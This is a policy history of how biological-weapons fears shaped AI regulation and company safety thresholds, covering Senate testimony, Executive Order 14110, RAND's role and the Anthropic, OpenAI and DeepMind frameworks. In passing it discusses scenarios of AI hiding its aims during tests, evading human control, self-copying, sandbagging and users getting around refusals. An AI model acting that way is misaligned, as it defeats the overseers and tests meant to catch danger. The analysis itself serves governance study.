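The viruses in Blumenthal's remark and Amodei's testimony come from different kinds of attacker. In the 2008 and 2022 scenarios, the AI is the attacker. It has its own aim, makes the plan, and uses people to carry it out. In Amodei's medium-term case, the attacker is a person, and the AI is an adviser that explains what the person doesn't understand.

This change removes several of the hardest parts of the older argument. Nobody has to show that an AI would want to kill people, because some people already want to. The AI only has to be better informed than a determined amateur, not superintelligent. It also doesn't have to keep its computers running after everyone is dead, which was the problem with replacing nanomachines with a virus. But the argument now depends on new premises, which are that some people would carry out such an attack, that lack of knowledge is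 what stops them, and that a chatbot gives them more knowledge than they could get elsewhere. Its conclusion is also weaker, since an attack that kills a great many people still falls far short of the extinction described in *AGI ruin*.

The scenario of an AI that orders what it needs from a laboratory did reach the Senate, where Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, testified beside Amodei. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) describes an autonomous AI that orders DNA from biotechnology companies and hires people who might not realise what they are helping to make. This is very close to Yudkowsky's story, including the unwitting helper, but Bengio classed it as the use of AI as "an intentionally harmful tool". He presented it as the extreme future version of a malicious person's request, in which the person supplies the goal and the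 AI does everything else.

Elsewhere in the testimony he used biology only as an illustration. He asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI to copy itself, earn money by fraud, manipulate elections or design biological weapons, and said that safety would require strong guarantees that it could do none of these. A senator who found one example implausible would still have had to consider the others. His proposals did not depend on the weapons example either. He wanted governments to act on who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems do as intended, how capable they are, and how far they can affect the world.

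Testers can do more to evaluate a model as an adviser than as an attacker. They can compare its answers with an expert's, see whether it refuses, and run an uplift study with beginners. The results may be imprecise, but the tests address each part of the claim.

She can test some of the abilities an AI attacker would need, such as copying itself to another computer or buying things online. Amodei mentioned that the non-profit Alignment Research Center was developing tests of whether systems could escape control. These tests measure ability, but the scenario also depends on what the system would choose to do. A system that was hiding its aims, as in the third phase of Bostrom's takeover plan, would have good reason to behave well during a test.

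Biological tests are still relevant whether the attacker is a person using AI or an AI acting for itself, but not equally. If a model can coach a beginner through dangerous work, that is a concern in both cases, because an AI attacker would have the same knowledge. If it can't, the result is reassuring about amateurs with chatbots but is weak evidence about an AI attacker, which could hire an expert or use another route.

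### Where the concern came from

Much of the biological concern had its own history. Spiez Laboratory's conferences are held to look for developments that affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, speakers often feel prompted by the invitation to think about how others could misuse their work. Urbina's demonstration came about this way. By Ekins's account, White House science and national security staff got in touch afterwards, in March 2022, three months before Yudkowsky published *AGI ruin*. Ekins spoke that June to the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials.

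The work on chatbots also draws on older biosecurity concerns. Soice and colleagues date the case for screening all DNA orders to 2006, coincidentally the year Yudkowsky drafted his DNA-order scenario. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the classroom exercise, had written in 2022 about preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release pandemics. He and his co-authors call their proposals "nonproliferation", a term from arms control, and two of their listed affiliations, SecureBio and SecureDNA, are biosecurity organisations. Sandbrink relies on histories of weapons programmes. Neither paper's argument depends on superintelligent AI.

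The White House list also fits a concern with who can obtain weapons. It refers to lowering barriers to weapons, and it includes radiological risks, which no version of the pathogen story explains.

Some evidence points the other way, but most of it shows contact between the two groups, not that one borrowed from the other. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, funded Sandbrink's doctoral research, and Sandbrink thanked Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, for comments. But Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity for its own sake. Ekins's list for April 2022 includes both an AI risk group at MIT and a seminar on catastrophic biological risks, so people with either interest could have taken up his work. Bengio's DNA passage is the clearest case of shared detail. He links there to Urbina's article and to a news story about GPT-4 hiring a worker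 online, which suggests he was using recent events to make an older scenario credible.

Amodei's Senate testimony is the strongest evidence that people worried about general capability had their own reason for choosing biology. He said that long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily. In Anthropic's view, governments might do better to start with the nearer dangers and treat them as "practice" for the later ones, which Amodei also thought were real. He called biology a grave threat in its own right, so this strategy doesn't mean he regarded it as a pretext. He based his concern on Anthropic's own research, and on similar concerns that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had raised with the Senate in March, rather than on the pathogen story. He also said he had briefed officials, who found the results disquieting.

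On this evidence, the biosecurity specialists supplied the content of the concern, which was the amateur, the missing knowledge and the screening of orders. At least one leading figure in the general debate then gave it priority, partly because policymakers could act on it. It is harder to tell whether the pathogen story had first made biology a natural subject for people like him. Biology could have come first because of its severity alone, and nothing he told the senators rules that out.

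The practice he has in mind would only partly prepare a government for an AI that acted for itself. A government that learns to test models for biological misuse will gain staff, access to the companies and some experience of stopping a release, all of which would still be useful. The tests would be much less useful, because they measure what a model can teach a person.

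## October 2023: the US executive order lists three dangers as examples

On 30 October 2023, three months after Amodei's testimony, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to report to the federal government on the most powerful AI models they were training. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so Biden didn't need a vote in Congress, but a later president could cancel it without one. Much of the order dealt with jobs, privacy, civil rights and visas for skilled workers. The requirements for powerful models are in Section 4.

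### The definition

Those duties concern a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data that people haven't labelled. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

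The order then used the words "such as by" to introduce three ways a model might pose such a risk. It could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. It could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Or it could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

Legally, the three dangers are examples of a wider category. A model that seriously threatened public health in some other way would also meet the definition, and a company couldn't avoid it just by proving that its model posed none of the three. Deleting the weapons example wouldn't change the category.

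A company might have argued that an unlisted danger had to be about as grave as the listed ones, because lawyers often read a general phrase in light of the examples attached to it. The requirements of size and breadth also exclude specialised programs, however dangerous, such as Urbina's program for proposing toxic molecules. A model with safeguards, such as refusing to discuss weapons, still meets the definition if it has the underlying ability. This is sensible, since some of the MIT students had got around chatbots' refusals.

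Of the three examples, evading human control is the closest to loss of control, but the wording doesn't specify who does the evading. It could be a model that hides its aims, as in Bostrom's takeover plan, or a person who uses a model to get past an overseer. Either way, the drafters did not limit the danger to weapons.

### Two compute thresholds

Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to turn the definition into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the Secretary set those conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as strings of DNA. At the rate Heim and Koessler calculated for Nvidia's A100 chip, reaching 10²⁶ operations in a week would take about 530,000 chips running at full speed, and reaching 10²³ would take about 530.

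The higher figure was a proxy for general capability, and would have applied even to a model with no knowledge of biology. It let the government act on a worry about powerful models without first deciding which route to disaster mattered. But the careful wording about serious risks had little effect in the meantime, because a company could tell whether it had to report by counting operations.

Biology was the only danger in the definition with its own threshold, the lower of the two. The drafters reused 10²⁶ for cyberattacks, in a planned rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models. Section 4 gives no reason for either number. The drafters probably chose the lower one because biological design tools, which Sandbrink had distinguished from chatbots that June, take far less computing power to train than leading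 chatbots.

The order's weapons example and its lower reporting threshold seem to address different biological risks. The example, which is part of the order's definition, concerns non-experts, who would mostly turn to chatbots, whereas the threshold of 10²³ operations on sequence data covers tools that mainly help people who already have the skills. These tools also fit the definition badly, because a model trained mostly on gene sequences hasn't learned from broad data and few people outside biology would use it. The simplest explanation is that the drafters wanted to hear about such models whether or not they met the definition.

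### What companies had to report, and what the government had to study

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training and the model's parameters from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days and 10²³ in about 17 minutes.

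The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, finding and exploiting software weaknesses, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to obtain a licence, run any particular test or stop training a model that did badly.

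The four subjects on the executive order's reporting list match, in the same sequence, four of the five in the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July. The drafters left out societal risks and narrowed biological, chemical and radiological risks to biological weapons. This close match is good evidence that the list came from the July commitments. Concern about who can obtain weapons shaped those commitments more than any story of an AI acting alone did.

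The order's definition of dangerous models was open-ended, but this interim list of the evidence companies had to report covered only the items it named. Deceiving human overseers is one of the definition's three examples, yet a company that had tested its model for deception did not have to report the result.

The government's own studies concentrated on weapons, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and how AI might help counter them. It also had to recommend how to oversee the relevant models, including through required safety tests. The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study would examine how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, and whether the government's pathogen data should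 be available for training AI models. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could produce threats, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones.

Biden also acted on companies that make DNA to order, the service on which Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario depended. He directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders and customers, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grant holders buy from suppliers that followed it. Earlier that year, Soice and colleagues had called for screening of all orders. Unlike a chatbot's refusals, screening would hinder an AI system ordering DNA for itself as well as a human attacker.

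### RAND's part in Section 4

RAND, the research organisation headed by Jason Matheny, helped the White House with the order, but accounts differ on how much. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the fullest public accusation, a letter from its senior Republican, Senator Ted Cruz. Cruz wrote that Matheny acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz contrasted this with a December 2023 Politico article reporting that a senior RAND scientist and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4.

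Cruz added that the order adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran a RAND centre on technology and security, had made to senators in his 19 September 2023 testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. But the letter only cites the testimony and the order together, without matching any recommendation to a provision.

RAND's funding is better documented. An earlier Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. In September he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. In April, Alstott circulated a proposal to license advanced AI, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff. RAND's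 spokesperson confirmed the email Alstott sent with the proposal, but said that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

Cruz inferred a motive from these connections. He told Matheny that the order would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies", and presented it as part of a campaign to censor Americans. Section 4 offers little support for the censorship charge, since its closest provisions concern labelling AI-generated content. The charge of favouring large companies is more plausible, because reporting rules can burden newcomers. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson had told Politico the opposite, that rules aimed at frontier models cost only the companies rich enough to build them. The 10²⁶ threshold fits his description, but a small biology company could conceivably have crossed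 the lower threshold.

The evidence that funders dictated the order's contents is weak. Matheny had warned the Senate about AI and biology in March, before either grant. In April he told lawmakers that large models could help produce "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons, disinformation campaigns at scale", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Earlier influence is still possible, since Open Philanthropy had paid for almost all of the Georgetown University centre that Matheny founded in 2019. But donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) points out about officials from that centre. The order also lacked the licensing system that Alstott had proposed, though a president would have struggled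 to create one without Congress.

RAND's public replies to journalists narrow the claim without denying it. After Biden left office, a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order, which is consistent with RAND staff having sent drafts. Cruz had asked in his letter for a detailed account of their work and the name of every RAND employee involved.

The role of Alstott's centre matters to the question of where the order's biological example came from, because he had argued publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, with biology as a leading concern. If his colleagues drafted Section 4, people who used the biological example in their arguments also helped to write the rule. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, he said that lack of knowledge had historically protected people from biological weapons and that AI could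 remove that protection. He added that "bio is just one example", and that the same applied to chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The definition's "such as by" also presents biology as an example, though the resemblance can't establish who chose those words. In Alstott's account a person uses AI to fill a gap in knowledge, which supports the view that the order's example came from the argument about misuse and not from the emailed-DNA story.

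### Whether biology justified the rest

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticised the order's biological premises early in 2024 in *AI Biorisk*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He complained that Amodei had given senators little evidence, and that a prominent paper from the Center for the Governance of AI cited other papers that offered no evidence. He also cited an experiment that RAND had published the week before, in which some teams planned a hypothetical biological attack using only the internet and others also used a language model. RAND found "no statistically significant difference" in how viable the plans were. RAND had advised on the order, yet it published evidence against one of the order's premises, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RAND's funders controlled its findings.

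Ball was right that the public evidence was thin. The MIT exercise had no comparison group, and the Homeland Security evaluation wasn't due until three months after companies had to start reporting. But RAND's result applied only to the models it tested, and Ball noted that RAND hadn't named them. A reporting requirement is also one way for a government to find out whether a threat is real.

His larger complaint was that fear of biological weapons had "captured the minds of federal policymakers" and was supporting proposals to regulate AI in general. If biology were deleted from the order, the 10²⁶ threshold, the reports on computing clusters and the duties concerning software, tools and self-replication would remain. The lower threshold, most of the weapons studies and one of the four reporting subjects would go. The case for those particular measures therefore depended on biology, but the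 case for the general reporting duty did not. Fear of biological weapons may still have made officials more willing to accept the whole package, but the order's text can't show whether it did.

Ball's strongest objections are to a rule that would forbid any model below some government standard. He argued that the government couldn't enforce one without something like China's internet controls, because data, software and finished models are freely available and a terrorist would ignore the rule anyway. The order contained no such ban. Its reporting requirement applied to developers, so it didn't depend on whether a terrorist using their models would comply. The objection has more force against models that anyone can download and modify, and for those Biden had ordered only a public consultation.

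Ball also thought compute thresholds were a misguided attempt to make AI "legible" to the state, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott. If better software reduced the computation needed for a given ability by 10%, officials would have to decide whether to lower the threshold by 10%, and the answer might differ from model to model. Ball cited the French company Mistral, which had matched a 2022 OpenAI model on standard tests with a model about a quarter of its size. The Commerce Department could have revised the threshold, but it would always have been working from older models. Ball preferred to regulate the physical steps of making a weapon. He supported the executive order's screening of DNA purchases and wanted it to be mandatory.

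### Whether the harm was too vague

In January 2026, Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, made nearly the opposite complaint in *The LLM Mirage*. They argue that American officials never settled which harm they were trying to prevent, so "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective". The "mirage" is the belief that danger grows with the computation used to train large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

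They trace this belief partly to research from 2017 onwards showing that models improved predictably as developers used more data and computation. In 2020, Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar, argued that computing power gave the United States an unusually durable advantage, because only a few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. Matheny later brought him into the White House, where Buchanan helped restrict chip sales to China. On this account, compute thresholds derive partly from export control, independently of the pathogen story and biosecurity.

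Gupta and Reddie think this choice had two drawbacks. Counting operations overlooks small systems with serious military uses, such as the models with only millions of parameters that Ukrainian forces run on modest hardware. It also makes policy easy to abandon. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting exports of chips and model parameters, but within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule because of the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December the government approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected customers in China. Gupta and Reddie argue that because officials had never specified the harm, nobody had to show that it had become less likely.

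This reading of Executive Order 14110 is only partly right. Gupta and Reddie contrast its thresholds with a "task-based assessment", but the order's definition includes performance at dangerous tasks, and its operation counts were provisional. They describe the weapons and cyber examples but omit the third, evasion of human control. They also omit the lower biological threshold, which the drafters tied to a particular harm. Their evidence that aims drifted comes from export rules, but a government with a precise definition of the harm could still have decided that trade mattered more.

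Their point about small systems is much stronger. Urbina's demonstration on a 2015 Mac used far too little computation to reach either threshold, so a company repeating it would have had nothing to report. Any threshold high enough to capture only the most generally capable models will miss a narrow tool like this one.

Gupta and Reddie would replace the operation count with tests of what a system can do, and base the thresholds on the results. They define weaponisation as the deliberate use of an AI system, or its immediate ability, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or materially help with either. That is at least as broad as the order's definition, so testers would still need to know where to begin. Gupta and Reddie suggest CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and military functions, and call the three categories illustrative.

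### Revocation and what survived

Cruz tried to cancel the order in July 2024 by amending another bill, but the Commerce Committee blocked the amendment by 14 votes to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (notes to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*). A few days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) that required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, including policies and regulations.

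The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting duty, but lawmakers in Congress and several states had already begun to reuse the three-part list in their own bills. It also had no effect on companies' own thresholds, which Anthropic had begun to publish a month before Biden signed the order.

Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It covers frontier models that qualify by their cyber capabilities, one of the three dangers Biden's order gave as examples. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government will identify these models with classified tests and ask companies to submit them voluntarily for up to 30 days of examination before giving other trusted partners access. The director of the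 National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way (2026) objected that presidents had added and removed rules for frontier models several times since 2023, and that developers couldn't plan around them.

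## Late 2023 to 2026: company thresholds and how they were chosen

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed his order. No law required it to. The company promised to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. To keep that promise, it had to name the abilities in advance. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

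### The first three lists

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the American biosafety levels, which require laboratories to contain more dangerous organisms more strictly. That principle applies to both a model that might copy itself and one that might teach biology, so the name is poor evidence that Anthropic took its list of dangers from biosecurity. Anthropic also noted that the comparison was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs would deal with AI systems that nobody had built.

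The policy applied only to catastrophes that a model directly caused, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic classified its own models as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it crossed either a misuse threshold or an autonomy threshold, counting any abilities that someone could add for less than 1% of its training cost.

A model would reach the misuse threshold if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could do using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic made biological weapons its "first area of effort", but it had yet to work out with biosecurity experts which abilities would matter, and it acknowledged that people disagreed about this. A model would reach the autonomy threshold by scoring 50% on a list of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and copy itself, with nobody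 trying to stop it.

Anthropic gave biology priority but defined the risk of an AI acting on its own more exactly. This counts against the theory that companies chose biology because it was easier to define. Biology may have been easier in another way, since a company can hire biosecurity experts. The 50% figure was also less informative than it looks because, like other tests of ability, it doesn't measure whether the model would try to escape.

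Anthropic developed the autonomy tests with ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center whose work Amodei had mentioned to the Senate. The team later became a separate non-profit, METR. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the team also helped Anthropic write the policy, and OpenAI's framework is similar in structure to the outline that ARC Evals published. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Karnofsky writes that he worked with METR in 2023 to define such policies and argue for them in public.

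This is stronger evidence that the thresholds descend from earlier arguments about AI catastrophe than the wording of Biden's order provides. A man who had argued that AI could defeat humanity by whatever means it chose helped design the format of the company thresholds, which pairs an ability with a safeguard. But this doesn't show that he or METR put biology on the list.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded a model's risk from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if every grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if every grade was high or lower.

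Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reached "high" for CBRN if it let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create any kind of threat. It reached "critical" if it let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, let anyone create a known one, or could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. This last criterion came closer than any other early company threshold to the story of an AI that has an organism made. But OpenAI said it included the criterion because automation would allow attacks on a massive scale, and the wording doesn't specify whether a person or the model starts the process.

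OpenAI defined autonomy in about as much detail. A model was "high" if it could do open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself. It was "critical" if it could survive and copy itself outside the company with little instruction, escape despite the company's security, or do AI research entirely alone, such as finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computation. OpenAI's reason was that such a model might set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which each improvement makes the next one easier. The threshold made the general capability concern part of company policy two months after Biden's order.

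OpenAI also said it had tried to choose the fewest tripwires that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. If it had succeeded, a model would have to cross one of the four tripwires before it could cause any catastrophe OpenAI had foreseen. OpenAI gave no argument that it had succeeded. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophe that nobody had yet identified. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy but thought that the critical thresholds, and the high threshold for autonomy, were set too high.

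Google DeepMind set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model reached the first biological level if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats and so do more severe harm than by other means. DeepMind didn't specify which safeguards each level required. As Karnofsky points out in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the company would decide case by case, and it planned to match safeguards to levels in a later version.

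### An example for explaining the rule

Karnofsky wrote that paper for readers unfamiliar with the idea behind the three policies. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model if they aren't. His worked example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. In his notes, he describes a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives this user a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%.

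The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably keeps a determined attacker from getting such advice. It must also store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

Karnofsky calls this threat an illustrative example, and it is one in the strict sense, because his argument for if-then commitments would be just as good with a hacking tool in place of the weapons adviser. But a company that makes such a commitment has to name a specific capability, which then becomes an essential part of the rule. All three companies had adopted something like his example before he published it. When he describes the danger as commonly discussed, he cites the definition in Biden's order and a declaration signed by 29 countries, not his own earlier writing about takeover.

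He thought the format could appeal both to people who expected dangerous abilities soon and to people who doubted they would ever appear, because the sceptics would expect to do little beyond testing. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk by METR's policy director, makes the same argument and adds, from experience, that company leaders tend to see safety and security teams as nice to have until they realise that missing safeguards could delay the next model. Then they hire more people for those teams.

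Karnofsky acknowledged that the format suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents, and that the most important risks may turn out to be ones "that no one has thought of yet". His partial answer was that different threats often need the same safeguards. If a company protects its models from theft because it fears biological weapons, it also protects them from people who would steal them for other purposes. This is a good reply to the charge that the lists cause neglect, but it covers only shared safeguards, and not, for instance, refusal training, which is aimed at human users.

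### Karnofsky's five criteria

Karnofsky (2024) returned to the subject that December in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, asking how to choose X. He wrote that the companies had published their tripwires without explaining how they chose them. He didn't blame them, because thorough research on every part of a policy could have taken years while models kept improving. His criticism is slightly too strong for OpenAI, which had printed a short rationale beside each grade. But those rationales explain why an ability would be dangerous, and give little idea of how OpenAI chose its four categories or where to draw the lines.

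Karnofsky proposed five criteria for tripwires. A tripwire should have a plausible threat model, an account of how the ability would lead to harm. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need advance planning, since a company can adopt easy ones at once. The possible damage should be very high, by which he meant a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The description should help people design a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could, in principle, run and use for important decisions. Finally, the ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

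He ended up with six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons (one for help to novices and one for help to state programmes), two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion, and one for the automation of AI research. He did not apply his criteria to the general capability concern, but it is easy enough to do so.

| Criterion | Model that coaches a novice in making a weapon | Model that automates AI research | Model that "finds some route to catastrophe" |
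|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible threat model | A willing attacker gains the expert he lacked | Progress speeds up, with dangers that are hard to list in advance | The description assumes the harm without explaining it |
| Difficult safeguards | Reliable refusals and protection from theft | Protection from hostile states and a plan for AI that acts against its makers | At least as difficult, since nobody knows which route to block |
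| Very high damage | Trillions of dollars, judging by Covid-19 | Possibly extinction, though Karnofsky calls this debatable | Very high by definition |
| Guide to a limit eval | Novices try a safe task of similar difficulty, with and without the model | The model does researchers' work, or the company measures its own rate of progress | No particular task to set |
| Might emerge soon | Human advisers can already do it | Human researchers can already do it, and companies want to automate them | No human ability to compare it with |

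The general concern does at least as well as the others on damage and difficulty, but badly on the threat model, the test and the comparison with people. Karnofsky wanted a threat model because an if-then commitment may force a company to delay a valuable product, and judging whether that burden is justified requires some estimate of how the harm would happen. He wanted a guide to testing because the existing tests were much easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy test is clearly not dangerous, but once models start passing, a vague threshold leaves companies free to decide what the result means. He compared models with human experts to avoid "entirely speculative scenarios" in which an AI can affect the world in arbitrary ways.

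That last reason is close to the general concern, which is that a system could affect the world in ways its makers didn't foresee. Asking what would happen if everyone had a human expert at their disposal is a sensible way to think about the next few years, but it can't reveal dangers from abilities that no human expert has.

The table is a little unfair to the general concern, because nobody would propose "finds some route to catastrophe" as a test item. A more practical version would list the abilities that most routes need. Karnofsky considered a tripwire of this kind, for planning, coordination and evading oversight, but left it among the "more possible tripwires" that he hadn't worked out. People have those abilities, and testers can give a model long projects that require them. By his criteria, the tripwire mainly lacked a threat model, since he expected the resulting risks to be hard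 to predict. Yet his 2022 argument was about a huge population of AI systems with roughly human abilities working together against people. The ability to coordinate in this way was central to that argument, but two years later it wasn't among his six main tripwires.

He would probably reply that the tripwire for automated AI research is enough. He thought tests of research ability would also measure how well models solve problems and work together, and he treated the tripwire as an early warning for research on weapons, robots and surveillance. He estimated that a leading company has at most a few hundred people on its main research teams, and that a model that could replace them might be equivalent to hiring hundreds of thousands more. Painter calls the tripwire the "big tent" threshold, because once AI systems are improving themselves, a company can no longer confidently rule out biological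 weapons or any other danger.

This is the best available way to turn the general concern into a regulatory target. It has a measurable ability, a comparison with people and an explanation of why other dangers would follow. But it relies on automated research arriving before, or along with, the other dangerous abilities. Karnofsky thought this likely because companies are working hard to automate their own research, which gives quick results and needs little physical work. A model that was good at deceiving and organising people but mediocre at machine learning would not reach the threshold.

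His procedure also favoured the abilities already on the lists. He began with four areas that covered nearly all earlier proposals, and anyone who started there would probably have finished with a similar list. He talked to company teams, government AI safety institutes and subject experts, then roughly estimated the damage with and without safeguards. He published none of the estimates in detail and acknowledged that no in-depth public threat model existed for any of the six. The paper discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, though the criteria don't obviously favour either company.

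### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

The companies changed their lists as the models changed. Anthropic's October 2024 version required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help develop CBRN weapons or do AI research autonomously, according to the summary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Automated research had replaced self-copying on Anthropic's list. Painter also came to see automated research as a more important turning point than self-copying. He recalls that the first policies didn't include it, which is true of Anthropic's but not of OpenAI's.

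Anthropic's biological threshold also became much more exact. The Frontier Model Forum reprints it as significant help to people who have a basic background in science or technology, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise. The help is measured against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic had planned in its first policy to consult experts, and their advice evidently informed the new threshold.

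By May 2025, six of the Forum's members had thresholds for help to people with little expertise, but they measured that help against different baselines. OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time of the comparison. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If public tools improve every year, a new model may add little to them even while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A fixed baseline captures that growth, but after some years it no longer reflects the tools people have.

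In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the new version, a model with a "high" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "critical" ability needs them during development. OpenAI kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of "research categories", which also includes self-copying, long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests ("sandbagging") and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI studies the abilities in this tier, but they don't trigger safeguards as the tracked ones do.

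According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. They found no explanation of which criterion each excluded risk had failed. The measurability criterion openly excludes risks from the main list when nobody yet knows how to test for them. Karnofsky's requirement of a limit eval had the same effect, but less openly.

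The revision also dropped two of the four CBRN weapons, although they are among the oldest fears of mass destruction. It kept one category for the general concern and defined it more sharply than before, so weapons didn't simply displace everything else. A model crosses one self-improvement threshold if it produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The revision is narrower than the Beta, though. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it no longer includes a dedicated effort to find unknown categories of risk.

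In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its framework. It covers models persuasive enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. Version 3 also had thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", which concern a model that might work out how to get round human control. DeepMind described these as exploratory and for illustration only, and set no level of acceptable risk for them, so they did not serve as targets.

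Some of DeepMind's other thresholds became vaguer in the same revision. Stelling and colleagues report that version 2 defined the automated research threshold as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. Version 3 referred only to "historical rates". The CBRN threshold no longer mentioned scientific protocols and referred instead to help in "reference scenarios".

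### Twelve frameworks compared

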